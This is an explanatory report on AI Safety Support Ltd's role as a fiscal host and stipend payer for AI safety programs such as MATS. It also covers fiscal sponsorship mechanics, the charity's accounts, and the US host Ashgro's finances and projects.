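# AI Safety Support as a fiscal host and stipend payer for AI safety programs

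## What AI Safety Support was and what a fiscal host does

AI Safety Support (AISS) was a small organisation that helped people start work in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. JJ Hepburn and Linda Linsefors founded it in 2020. Both had already organised events for aspiring researchers, such as AI Safety Camp, a part-time program in which newcomers try out a research project in a team. AISS did field-building, which means it tried to increase the number and ability of researchers rather than do research itself. Hepburn paused AISS's own services indefinitely in 2023.

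Less visibly, the Australian charity behind AISS also received grants for other people's projects and paid the money out, including, for a time, the stipends of scholars in MATS, a large mentored research program. This soon involved far more money than the rest of its work. According to CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd*, a profile built from Australian public registers, the charity's revenue was $154,000 in 2021, $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023 (presumably in Australian dollars). It had the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff.

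AISS aimed to help newcomers who were early in their careers, working independently, or moving over from another field. One of its stated principles was "helping instead of vetting", which meant that nobody had to prove their worth before getting help. Hepburn explained the reason in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, a set of interview notes from 2021, arguing that assessing people is slow and expensive and that some capable people have nothing to put on a form that would show their ability. From talking to applicants for a role, including rejected ones, Hepburn found that someone who listed only membership of a group might have founded it.

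Most of the help was conversation. Hepburn met about two new people a week. He worked out who each person should talk to, helped them make contact, and followed up later to keep them to their plans. He had stopped telling people to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to individuals and projects, because they always put it off. Instead, he told them to draft an application, which at least got them to read the form.

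AISS also surveyed people about what was holding up their careers and answered their wishes one by one, in a list later posted as *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*. Many answers were links, but some were blunt, such as that junior researchers generally don't get job security. The list also pointed to AISS's online events, its mentorship program and the AI Alignment Slack, a chat group with a channel for people applying to graduate school. AISS also had a newsletter and a large page of resources, *Lots of links*, which Linsefors was still updating in December 2024, well after the pause, though it now directs confused newcomers to another group, AI Safety Quest. *Free health coaching for anyone working on AI safety* describes how a coach named Shay, who had already been giving free sessions, was able to take many more clients through a partnership with AISS funded by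 a donation.

### The project, the charity and Ashgro

AISS was a project that offered advice, events, a newsletter and hosting. AI Safety Support Ltd is the registered Australian charity that could legally receive a grant and pay it out. When Hepburn paused the project in 2023, the charity continued to host other projects.

Ashgro, which Hepburn leads, is a separate US charity, incorporated in Delaware, that hosts AI safety projects. The public grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process funded mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, shows AI Safety Support Ltd as a receiving charity in the first half of 2023 and Ashgro from the second half. The two are registered in different jurisdictions and have separate accounts, so a statement about one is not evidence about the other.

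In its first months, AISS was looking for a fiscal host itself, because two donors, one in Canada and one in the US, had pledged money only if they could deduct it from their taxes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists Rethink Charity as the organisation to receive the $200,000 that Tallinn gave AISS in 2021.

### How a grant passes through a host

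A fiscal host, or fiscal sponsor, is a charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no charity of its own. The host does not normally fund the project. It sells the use of its legal status and its back office. A clear account is *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a forum post by a staff member of Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team, which provides such services and so has an interest in their appeal. Together with the description in Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, it gives roughly this sequence:

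1. The project's leader looks for a funder and reaches an agreement with a host, often before applying.
2. The funder approves the project and pays the grant to the host.
3. The host holds the money for that project and tells the leader how much is left.
4. The host signs contracts with the people who do the work, pays them, and covers the project's other expenses.
5. The host keeps the books and files the tax and regulatory returns.
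6. The host answers to the authorities for whether the money served a charitable purpose.

The project remains responsible for doing the research, raising the money, and recruiting and managing the team. Convergence, an AI safety research charity that hosts a handful of outside teams, states this division explicitly. It wants projects that spend at least $100,000 a year and have strong funding prospects, and it warns that a refusal often reflects its own lack of capacity.

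### Hosting a project, passing on a grant, paying a stipend

How much the host takes over depends on the contract. Under comprehensive sponsorship, which lawyers call Model A, the project legally becomes part of the host and has no separate organisation of its own. Ashgro's *FAQs* describe this as its usual arrangement, with the project's leader hired as an Ashgro employee. Other staff become employees or contractors of the host, which may sponsor their work visas.

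In a looser arrangement, the project keeps its own legal entity, and the host only receives the grant and passes it on. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* describes a host receiving earmarked money and re-granting it to further the group's goals. Allied Media Projects (AMP), a US host, has a similar arrangement that covers only the funding, and the project's own entity stays responsible for its taxes and liabilities.

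Paying stipends involves even less. A stipend is a fixed sum for a trainee's or researcher's living costs. A charity can pay one without employing the recipient or taking over the program that selected them, but it needs to know how much each person is owed and be able to show why the payment was charitable.

AI Safety Support Ltd seems to have worked mostly at this lighter end. CivicGraph (2026) lists $5.6 million in total expenses for the charity's 2023 financial year, including $4.7 million in grants, all but $131,000 of which went abroad. With 2.3 full-time staff, the charity cannot have employed many of the people this money supported. It may have engaged some of them as contractors, and the register's categories are coarse, but the figures fit a charity that passed money on to projects much better than one that employed the people working on them.

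### Why the funder wants a charity

Much of the demand for hosts comes from funders' rules. Ashgro explains that private foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends grants) commonly require the recipient to be a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. These charities are exempt from most income tax, and their donors may be able to deduct gifts.

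Paying anyone else, especially abroad, requires paperwork. Manifold Markets' *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*, working notes about a US charity that makes such grants, conclude that the charity must do more than decide a project is charitable. It also has to document the reason, get a detailed account of spending from the foreign recipient, and stop paying if the money goes to something the tax authority would not accept. A funder that pays a fiscal host passes much of this work to the host.

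The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) was open only to organisations that were charities or had a charity as host. It asked for the receiving charity's tax number and whether that charity had already agreed to administer the grant. A foreign charity could qualify if it could show that it was equivalent to a US public charity. This explains why the grant list names the receiving charity for a $269,000 grant to Holtman Systems Research in 2023 as "AI Safety Support Ltd - Equivalency Determination". An equivalency determination is a formal finding that a foreign body meets the US standard, and having one made the Australian charity useful to American funders.

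The rule had exceptions, even at SFF. Its list for later in 2023 includes $643,000 for Apollo Research, an AI safety group, with no receiving charity, and by 2026 several companies appear as direct recipients. A host therefore lets more funders pay a project, though some funders don't require one.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a funder awards $100,000 to a three-person project on testing AI models. The leader lives in Germany, the programmer in India and the third researcher in Canada. They have no legal entity, and the funder can pay only a US public charity, so they find a US host. The two fees below, 5% and 10% of the project's revenue, are the ends of the range that Ashgro gives as typical. The percentage depends on the project's size, number of employees and complexity.

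| | Fee of 5% | Fee of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Host's fee | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Left for the project | $95,000 | $90,000 |
| Equal share for each person | $31,667 | $30,000 |

The shares are calculated before deducting employment taxes, bank charges and the project's computing costs. The two fees differ by $5,000, or $1,667 per person.

For that money, the team does not have to found a charity, apply for tax exemption, write financial policies or file annual returns. The host works out how it can lawfully engage a person in each of the three countries, draws up the contracts, sends the payments and keeps records of what the grant bought. Misjudging whether someone is a contractor or an employee can lead to fines and back pay, and three researchers are unlikely to know the rules in all three countries. The researchers still have to do the work, report on it,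 find the next grant and pay their own income tax. An aisafety.info coordinator credits Ashgro with helping to pay a global team and track its budget.

Convergence charges about 7% of what a project spends, while Ashgro charges a percentage of what the project receives. If Convergence's fee comes on top of spending, a $100,000 grant covers $93,458 of spending and a fee of $6,542. That is slightly better for the project than deducting 7% from the grant, which would leave $93,000. The hypothetical team would then fall just short of Convergence's minimum. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) charges 10% on projects below $1 million and 7% above that. Educopia charges new projects 15% for comprehensive sponsorship and 10% for re-granting, and asks for at least $150,000 in annual revenue. Ashgro is therefore among the cheaper hosts in this small group.

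AISS's hosting terms, including any fee, do not appear to be public. According to CivicGraph, it offered sponsorship to people who wanted to run projects without a legal entity. There was no formal application process, and the CivicGraph entry includes advice to email the founders. Any fee cannot be worked out from the charity's accounts, because the roughly $0.9 million of 2023 expenses that were not grants would include staff, AISS's own services and any bills the charity paid directly for projects. Ashgro's percentages are not evidence of what the Australian charity charged.

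### What a project gives up

The fee is the most obvious cost of hosting, and it may not be worth paying for a very small US project. One commenter on *How to accelerate your new EA organization* recommends that American groups expecting $50,000 or less incorporate and file the tax authority's short application instead. This may take a few months of correspondence but avoids a percentage fee afterwards. The invented team is too big for that route. Hosting is also slightly faster at the start, since FAS says a new project can begin using FAS's charitable status within one to two months.

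Later on, the host can slow a project down, because the project cannot pay a researcher or sign for a venue until the host acts. The host has good reason to be careful. Under comprehensive sponsorship it bears the liabilities of every project it holds, so a major lawsuit against one could hurt the host and all the others. Hosts therefore set rules on spending, hiring, travel and events, and on when a project may leave. Northeastern Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) notes that some hosts keep significant oversight and restrict the use of funds while others allow more autonomy, and it advises projects to choose a host whose mission matches theirs. That advice matters most under Model A, where the host has the final say over the project's assets and a leader who falls out with the host cannot simply leave with the money.

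Charitable status also limits political activity. Ashgro cannot host a campaign for a candidate, even one who promises to push for AI safety laws, and it can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation. Non-partisan policy research is allowed. These limits hardly affect technical projects, but a group that wants to lobby for a bill may need a different kind of organisation.

Projects also depend on their host's solvency, because the host holds their money in its own accounts and has to keep it separate and intact. AI Safety Support Ltd ended its 2023 financial year with $1.2 million in assets but only $27,000 in net assets, and its net assets had been slightly negative the year before. Most of the assets were presumably grant money already promised to projects, so this is not in itself alarming, but the charity had almost no reserves of its own if a payment went wrong or a funder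 asked for money back.

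## How MATS scholars were paid through AI Safety Support

MATS pairs people who want to do AI safety research with established researchers, who supervise them on a project for two or three months. It began in late 2021 and runs about twice a year, mostly in Berkeley, California. By October 2023, it had supported 155 scholars and 26 mentors, according to *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*. For the winter of 2023–24, 429 people applied and 63 took part.

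Scholars get housing, travel, office space, some meals and a stipend. For several years the stipend came from AI Safety Support Ltd, which funders and MATS usually call "AI Safety Support". A page on the MATS website identifies the payer as an Australian charity.

### Who did what

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group at Stanford University, ran the first rounds of MATS. *SERI MATS Program*, the announcement for the winter of 2022–23, describes MATS as a joint initiative of SERI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity that gives operational support to research groups. BERI received grants for the program. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the program's largest known funder, mentioned SERI when it described its June 2023 grants, but by November 2023 it mentioned only BERI and AI Safety Support. In 2024 the program began to receive grants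 through its own charity, MATS Research.

MATS's own staff did the day-to-day work. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, they chose 15 mentors for that summer's 60 scholars, decided how many scholars each mentor could take, and put on 23 seminars and nine workshops. Five coaches held 197 meetings with scholars about their research plans, careers and productivity. A community manager handled conflicts and helped people who were struggling.

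AI Safety Support Ltd had a much narrower role. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2024) explains that MATS provided office and housing support and refunded travel and computing costs, but gave scholars no other direct funding. AI Safety Support had offered grants to those who completed the program. The two organisations set the rate together, the only decision about MATS that the retrospective credits to AI Safety Support.

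Open Philanthropy loosely described a November 2023 grant to BERI as support for BERI's "collaboration with AI Safety Support" on MATS, but MATS's detailed accounts of its 2023 programs don't suggest that the two organizations ran the program together. The accounts attribute the selection, teaching and coaching to mentors and MATS staff. Scholars who worked fewer hours or weeks received proportionally less, so MATS presumably told AI Safety Support how much to pay each person.

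### The first two cohorts

AI Safety Support does not appear in the funding record for the first two cohorts. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 to BERI for the first cohort. Funding for the second cohort, in the summer of 2022, also went to BERI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists the total as $1,008,127. Open Philanthropy made that award in April 2022 and updated the amount in January 2023, so the original sum may have been different.

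The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also paid for the summer 2022 program, but the public record does not show who received the money. *April 2023*, the fund's report on 16 months of grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $316,000 for MATS in June 2022 under the name of Victor Warlop, one of the organisers. It also lists $27,000 paid to Warlop retroactively for managing the first two rounds. The fund lists grants by applicant, but an applicant's money can go to a host, so the $316,000 might have gone to Warlop, to BERI or to some other body.

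It is also unclear who paid the scholars that summer. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the organisers promised $6,000 for completing the training and a short trial project, and another $16,000 at the end of the eight-week research program, but didn't name a payer. That autumn they told applicants for the next round that SERI could not provide funding, and that the LTFF had offered to pay the same two sums. The program was therefore already relying on an outside payer before AI Safety Support became involved.

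AI Safety Support first appears in November 2022, when Open Philanthropy recommended giving it three grants totalling $1,538,000 for the winter 2022–23 cohort. Applications had closed in October. AI Safety Support may have taken over the stipends from the LTFF at that point, or the two may have shared them. At $22,000 for each person who completed both training and research, the grants would have covered about 70 people.

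### Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS

The table lists each grant's recipient and amount in US dollars. It leaves out $457,380 that Open Philanthropy (2022) gave Conjecture, an AI safety company, for office space and operations support when some scholars continued their research in London.

| Date | Purpose | AI Safety Support Ltd | BERI | MATS Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | First cohort | | $195,000 | |
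| April 2022 | Summer 2022 | | $1,008,127 | |
| November 2022 | Winter 2022–23 | $1,538,000 | $2,047,268 | |
| June 2023 | Summer 2023 | $1,240,840 | $428,942 | |
| November 2023 | Winter 2023–24 (BERI's grant names no cohort) | $732,631 | $2,641,368 | |
| May and June 2024 | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 | $2,381,609 | | $3,382,029 |
| October 2024 | Extension of the program | $709,567 | | |
| 2025 | Research expenses, winter 2024–25 | | | $2,321,550 |
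| May 2025 | General support over two years | | | $23,648,000 |
| **Total** | | **$6,602,647** | **$6,320,705** | **$29,351,579** |

From late 2022 to late 2023, Open Philanthropy funded MATS through both BERI and AI Safety Support Ltd, an Australian charity. For the winter of 2022–23, it gave BERI about $500,000 more than it gave the charity. The following summer, it gave BERI only about a third as much as it gave the charity. BERI may have had money left over from the winter, or MATS may have found other donors for its running costs.

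In 2024 MATS's new charity, MATS Research, replaced BERI as a recipient of these grants, while AI Safety Support Ltd, an Australian charity, continued to receive them. For the next two programs, Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $3,382,029 for MATS Research. Its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $2,381,609 for AI Safety Support, or 41% of the total. Open Philanthropy described both grants in almost identical words and didn't explain the division. Although MATS now had its own charity, it told applicants for the winter of 2024–25 to expect a $12,000 stipend from AI Safety Support, so that organization's share was probably for stipends.

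The figure for May 2025 comes from Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support*, which reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of the grant. The wiki marks the entry as having failed a source check, so the exact amount may be wrong. If it is correct, the grant to MATS Research was more than three and a half times the total Open Philanthropy had given AI Safety Support Ltd for MATS.

### What a scholar received

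Stipends fell in two steps, stayed low for about three years and then partly recovered. The table leaves out separate payments for training beforehand. The hourly rates assume a 40-hour week, and the Summer 2023 total is calculated from the hourly rate.

| Program | Stipend | Weeks | Per hour | Payer that MATS named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | $16,000 | 8 | $50 | None |
| Winter 2022–23 | $16,000 | 8 | $50 | LTFF |
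| Summer 2023 | $12,800 | 8 | $40 | Unclear |
| Winter 2023–24 | $12,000 | 10 | $30 | AI Safety Support |
| Winter 2024–25 | $12,000 | 10 | $30 | AI Safety Support |
| Summer 2025 | $12,000 | 10 | $30 | AI Safety Support |
| Winter 2026 | $14,400 | 12 | $30 | AI Safety Support |
| Winter 2027 | $19,200 | 12 | $40 | MATS |

The best-documented change is the cut from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24. Scholars that winter received $12,000 for ten weeks, $800 less than the summer 2023 scholars received for eight weeks ($12,800). At $40 an hour, the ten-week program would have paid $16,000.

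One commenter on *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* compared the $12,000 stipend with the $16,000 of a year earlier and said weekly pay had fallen 41%. The program lengths in the table give a fall of 40%, from $2,000 to $1,200 a week. The commenter blamed funding, and MATS said in the announcement that it was short of money.

MATS justified the new rate with a survey of its alumni. On average, they would have taken part for as little as $2,160 a month ($13.50 an hour), and 35% would have done so for nothing. Among the rest, the average minimum was $3,486 a month ($21.79 an hour). The new rate of $4,800 a month would have satisfied 85% of those surveyed. Drew and colleagues add that it was still higher than what comparable academic mentorship programs paid. Constellation, a Berkeley AI safety office, then adopted the same rate for its winter programs.

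The retrospective acknowledges an obvious weakness in the survey, which is that it covered only alumni. They already knew how useful the program had been to them, and the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the earlier stipend was too low. MATS had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. Some alumni with low minimums had savings or a job to go back to, and one said the money mattered mainly as a sign that the program was serious. Still, MATS could not fund everyone its mentors wanted, and it estimated that the lower rate made room for about 18 more scholars.

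### What the grants probably paid for

With 63 scholars at $12,000 each, stipends for the winter 2023–24 program come to $756,000. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $732,631 to AI Safety Support for that program, 97% of that amount. This suggests that the grant was for stipends, but Open Philanthropy described it as support for the program and gave no budget.

The grant also matches the bill less closely when a separate training phase is counted. Neel Nanda, one of the mentors, ran this phase before the main program, and 24 of his trainees received $4,800 each. That adds $115,200 and brings the bill to $871,200, of which the grant would cover 84%. Part-time scholars would have lowered the bill somewhat, and any fee that AI Safety Support Ltd charged would have raised it.

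MATS's estimate of 18 extra scholars gives a rough check on the larger figure. At $40 an hour, each scholar would have cost $16,000 and each trainee $6,400. The 24 trainees would have cost $153,600 of the $871,200, leaving $717,600, enough for about 45 scholars. That is 18 fewer than the 63 who took part. The match may be a coincidence, since MATS did not publish its calculation, but it suggests that the stipend budget was larger than the Open Philanthropy grant. Other donors could have made up the difference. MATS thanked several for that winter's program, including DALHAP Investments and donors on the funding platform Manifund.

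The summer 2023 grants fit less well. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,240,840 to AI Safety Support for that cohort, but 60 scholars at $12,800 each would have cost $768,000. Training payments might explain much of the remaining $472,840. If the 69 people who entered the training phase each received $6,000, as the program had promised the previous cohort, the total would be $1,182,000, within 5% of the grants. No source confirms that MATS still offered this payment in 2023, and the money may have gone to something else.

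The October 2024 grant went beyond ordinary stipends. According to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024), a record kept by the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, the $709,567 was for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research. If that means ten people in total, it comes to about $71,000 each, nearly six times the usual stipend. The money may have covered longer periods, higher pay or research costs.

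This arrangement was unusual for an extension. The regular AI Safety Support stipend covered only the main program, so scholars who wanted to stay on for several more months normally had to raise the money themselves. Many applied to the LTFF, which funded extensions for 30 of the 42 applicants from the winter of 2023–24.

### When MATS began to name itself as the payer

MATS still promised a $12,000 stipend from AI Safety Support in *Apply to MATS 8.0*, its announcement for the summer 2025 program. In the *Frequently Asked Questions* for the following program, which ran from January to March 2026, MATS wrote that it "cannot provide any funding" itself and that AI Safety Support had offered a stipend of $14,400.

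The sentence about the payer is unlikely to be left over from the summer 2025 program, although some other text on that page was. The summer program paid $12,000 for ten weeks, and the $14,400 in the sentence is the same weekly rate for twelve weeks. MATS must have revised the sentence for the longer program and kept AI Safety Support's name.

The wording had changed by the next year's applications, which opened on August 18, 2026. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* for the program starting in January 2027 states that "MATS provides a stipend of $1600 per week", or $19,200 for twelve weeks. MATS also now arranges the funding for extensions. It changed its description of the payer sometime between the application round of autumn 2025 and that of August and September 2026, so either body could have paid the stipends for the summer 2026 program.

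MATS Research received its large general grant in May 2025, several months before MATS told applicants for the winter 2026 program that it could not fund them, so having money in its own charity evidently did not end the arrangement at once. No Open Philanthropy grant to AI Safety Support Ltd names a cohort after winter 2024–25, although AI Safety Support was still due to pay scholars in summer 2025 and the following winter. MATS Research might have passed it the money for those stipends, or another donor might have given it directly.

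MATS's tax advice changed along with its description of the payer. In both versions, MATS warns participants that they may owe tax on the money under the rules of their country of residence. In the older version, it told them to regard the stipends as "private grants from a non-profit entity (AI Safety Support, not MATS)", given to individuals for independent research and for taking part in an educational seminar program in the US. In the newer version, it kept almost all of that sentence but removed the words in brackets. MATS has never publicly explained why it needed a separate payer.

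It is therefore unclear who legally pays the scholars now. The simplest reading of "MATS provides" is that MATS Research pays them itself, but MATS could also say this if another charity sent the payments on its behalf. The phrase "non-profit entity" fits MATS Research and AI Safety Support Ltd equally well. A grant agreement or payment record would settle the matter, but neither is public.

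## Other projects it hosted, and the US charity Ashgro

MATS was by far the largest project that AI Safety Support Ltd is known to have handled, but the charity also received grants for smaller ones. Open Philanthropy's records list some of these grants, and usually give their purpose but not what the charity did with the money.

### Smaller grants at AI Safety Support Ltd

Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $42,000 to expand Jaime Sevilla's research group, which studied trends in machine learning. The grant description is undated. Presumably the group had no charity of its own, and AI Safety Support Ltd paid the group's researchers or bills.

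The group was probably the forerunner of Epoch, a research organisation that Sevilla went on to direct. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $1,960,000 in June 2022, almost 47 times as large, for work on the same subject. The description of the smaller grant doesn't mention Epoch, so the evidence for the connection is the shared leader and subject. If the group did become Epoch, the $42,000 came before June 2022. Epoch later used another host and then became independent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity for $600,000 to Epoch in 2024, and Epoch's own organisation as the recipient in 2026.

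A much larger grant, of $617,000, was for participants in the Astra Fellowship, which paired independent AI safety researchers with experienced advisers for two- to three-month projects. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates the grant to January 2024. Open Philanthropy changed the amount that July, so the original sum may have been different.

The Astra grant's stated purpose was to support the participants, not to run the program, so AI Safety Support Ltd probably paid people someone else had chosen, as it did for MATS. Constellation, the Berkeley office that ran Astra, had adopted MATS's rate of $1,200 a week for its winter programs. At that rate, $617,000 would have paid about 51 people for ten weeks. This is only a rough estimate, because Open Philanthropy did not publish the number of fellows or a budget, and some of the money may have gone to other costs.

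The charity sometimes handled only part of a project's money. Open Philanthropy gave it $146,165 for the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which teaches machine learning skills to people interested in AI safety, and made a second grant for the same program to the company Conjecture. In April 2023, three charities shared $408,971 for research led by Owain Evans on whether AI models have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and their circumstances. According to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* (2023), the money was for salaries, office space and computing, and the other two recipients were BERI and Effective Ventures Foundation USA. The record doesn't show which charity paid for what.

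These four awards total between $0.8 million and $1.2 million, depending on the charity's share of the Evans grants. Open Philanthropy's grants to the charity for MATS totaled $6.6 million.

### The Australian charity's accounts

CivicGraph copies its figures from the statements that AI Safety Support Ltd filed with the Australian charity regulator. The figures are almost certainly in Australian dollars, although the site shows only a dollar sign.

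| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $154,000 | $3.0 million | $5.7 million |
| Expenses | $154,000 | $3.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Surplus or deficit | $0 | −$337 | $30,000 |
| Grants paid out | Not listed | $2.1 million | $4.7 million |
| Assets at year end | $350,000 | $1.3 million | $1.2 million |

A deficit of $337 on revenue of $3.0 million is too close to zero to be luck. The charity probably counted a grant as revenue only when it spent the money, and until then recorded the unspent part as a debt. This method would make revenue follow spending, and would also explain why the charity had almost no net assets.

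The grants the charity paid out, which CivicGraph also lists, made up about 70% of its expenses in 2022 and 84% in 2023. They are better evidence that the money went to other people's projects than equal revenue and spending, since a charity that spent every grant on its own staff could have the same totals. Donations were only $896 in 2023, so nearly all the revenue must have come from institutional grants or similar sources.

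CivicGraph's figures for AI Safety Support Ltd end with 2023, and its income since then is unknown. In June 2026 the site still described it as a registered charity. Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.4 million to it in May 2024, and MATS told scholars to expect stipends from it in early 2026, so it was probably still paying people then.

### Ashgro's growth and its projects

Hosting is Ashgro's main work, whereas it was one of several things AISS did. According to Cause IQ, a database of US charities, Ashgro was formed in 2022 and had revenue of $75,000 that year and $2.10 million in 2023. Revenue roughly doubled to $4.24 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that reproduces US charities' tax returns.

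One early project was Orthogonal, a research team working on AI alignment theory. It ran a fellowship in 2023 with three fellows and three mentors, held a two-week retreat for eight people, and published 11 technical posts and 10 on strategy. Another was Stampy, the project behind AISafety.info, which wrote material for newcomers. Ashgro also listed a program under AISS's name that subsidised treatment by a health professional who knew the AI safety field. Participants considered it a success, but it ended when the money ran out.

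Apart Research and Timaeus were also among the 2023 projects. Apart organises fellowships and hackathons (short events where teams try out research ideas). Some of this work led to academic papers in 2024. Timaeus studies how neural networks develop during training. Another project, *The Fund For AI Safety*, was set up to collect donations for other people's work, with part of each donation going to operating costs.

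Cause IQ also records a grant of $455,000 to Ashgro from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps donors give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended the same amount for Timaeus in the second half of 2023, with Ashgro as the receiving charity. Tallinn's money for Timaeus therefore probably went through Founders Pledge and then Ashgro before it reached the researchers.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe two of the fund's grants for smaller projects. One was $121,575 for Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Of this, $71,000 was a stipend and most of the rest was for contractors and other expenses. The other was $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for the field. That grant included $66,000 in stipends for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time workers.

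The fund's managers disagreed about the second grant. One strongly supported it, but two others who studied it doubted it was good enough, partly because the group was working on so many websites at once. The grant passed in a vote. Ashgro's role was to receive and administer the money, so its name on a grant does not show that it considered the project one of the best in the field.

### Where Ashgro's money went

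The Australian charity, AI Safety Support Ltd, paid out most of its money as grants, but in 2024 Ashgro paid out only $70,280 in grants, less than 3% of its $2.67 million in expenses. Ashgro spent $1.04 million on salaries, payroll taxes and benefits, and $0.92 million on fees for services, which would include payments to many of its contractors. It also paid for travel, rent and software. These figures fit comprehensive sponsorship, Ashgro's usual arrangement.

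Many of those people were outside the US. The return lists 61 workers in seven foreign regions, including 34 in Europe and 17 in East Asia and the Pacific, but only five employees on the US payroll. Ashgro spent $1.01 million on projects in Europe, or 38% of its total expenses. In East Asia and the Pacific it spent only $61,169, less than $3,600 per worker, so many people there were presumably part-time or did short jobs. The only contractor paid more than $100,000 was Remote Technology Services, which is probably the company Remote, a seller of international payroll and employment services.

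The return divides the expenses as follows.

| Type of cost, 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Program | $2,321,145 | 86.8% |
| Management | $351,838 | 13.2% |
| Fundraising | $0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **$2,672,983** | **100%** |

The return doesn't separate Ashgro's own expenses from those of its projects, so the 13% is not a reliable measure of the cost of hosting. For example, the return counts $39,622 of the chief executive's $44,675 in pay as a program cost. Some of the management costs may also belong to individual projects. Management costs were 8.3% of revenue, within the 5–10% that Ashgro normally charges, so fees could have covered most or all of them.

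Ashgro's revenue exceeded its expenses by $1.57 million in 2024. A US charity generally has to record a grant as revenue when the donor commits the money, even if the project will spend it the following year, so this surplus was not profit in the ordinary sense. At the end of 2024 Ashgro had net assets of $3.21 million, of which donors had restricted $2.91 million to particular purposes. The remaining $296,423 was unrestricted, up from $118,278 a year earlier and equal to about ten months of management costs.

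The $118,278 is a corrected figure. Ashgro's original 2023 return listed all $1.64 million of its net assets as unrestricted. After an audit, $1.52 million of that was reclassified as restricted. The total was right and Ashgro considered the change immaterial, but the original return made it look as if Ashgro had far more money of its own than it did.

### Which projects stayed

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists show only some of the projects that use Ashgro. In 2024 the fund recommended $830,000 for projects hosted only by Ashgro. This was about a fifth of Ashgro's revenue that year, so most of its revenue probably came from other sources. The table shows the receiving charity for each project, with a dash where the fund lists no grant. The 2025 entries come from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), which warns that some recommendations may change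 or never become grants.

| Project | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | – | Ashgro | Ashgro |
| Alignment Ecosystem Development (AISafety.com) | – | Ashgro | Ashgro |
| AISafety.info | Ashgro | – | Ashgro |
| Allelon, Gimbal | – | – | Ashgro |
| Timaeus | Ashgro | Its own charity | Its own charity |
| Agent Foundations Field Network, technical research | – | Ashgro | Principles of Intelligence |
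| Eisenstat Research Program | Ashgro and MIRI | Ashgro and MIRI | MIRI |
| Apart Research, Decode Research | Ashgro | – | – |
| Catalyze Impact, CORAL, Medronho | – | Ashgro | – |

Timaeus outgrew the arrangement and had its own charity by the 2025 round, after receiving $455,000 and then $343,000 through Ashgro. Ashgro describes its ideal project as temporary or too small to manage a charity, so one would expect successful projects to leave this way. The technical research arm of the Agent Foundations Field Network instead moved to Principles of Intelligence, a research charity that also hosts other groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had shared the Eisenstat program with Ashgro, became the program's only host. The fund does not explain either change.

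A dash is weaker evidence, because a project can stay with its host and not win a grant that year. Apart Research, for example, may have stayed with Ashgro after 2024 and raised money elsewhere. Projects also arrived from other hosts. AI Safety Camp's 2021 grant, for example, had gone to Rethink Charity.

The amounts recommended through Ashgro fell from about $1.6 million in 2025 to about $720,000 in 2026, including pledges that depend on matching donations. More than a third of the 2025 total was for one project, Medronho, which isn't on the 2026 list. The two projects that moved to other hosts together received $703,000 in 2026, nearly as much as all the projects still at Ashgro. Ashgro would have earned between $35,000 and $70,000 in fees for hosting both at its usual rates.

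Ashgro did not take over all the projects hosted by AI Safety Support Ltd, the Australian charity. Holtman Systems Research received its 2023 grant through AI Safety Support, but from 2024 on the fund lists Players Philanthropy Fund, a general US host, as the receiving charity for Holtman and a partner project.

### What hosted projects say about Ashgro

The available praise for Ashgro comes from testimonials it chose for its own website. Besides the AISafety.info coordinator, Ashgro quotes Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, who calls the team "very responsive" and knowledgeable about running nonprofits. Hoogland also says Ashgro handles much of Timaeus's administration efficiently and keeps improving its services. These comments predate Timaeus's move to its own charity.

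These comments are specific enough to be useful, but they can't show how often payments were late or how a dissatisfied project would describe the service. Repeated use is somewhat better evidence. AI Safety Camp and Alignment Ecosystem Development both named Ashgro in two successive rounds, and AISafety.info named it in 2024 and 2026. But changing hosts takes work, so a project might stay with a mediocre one.

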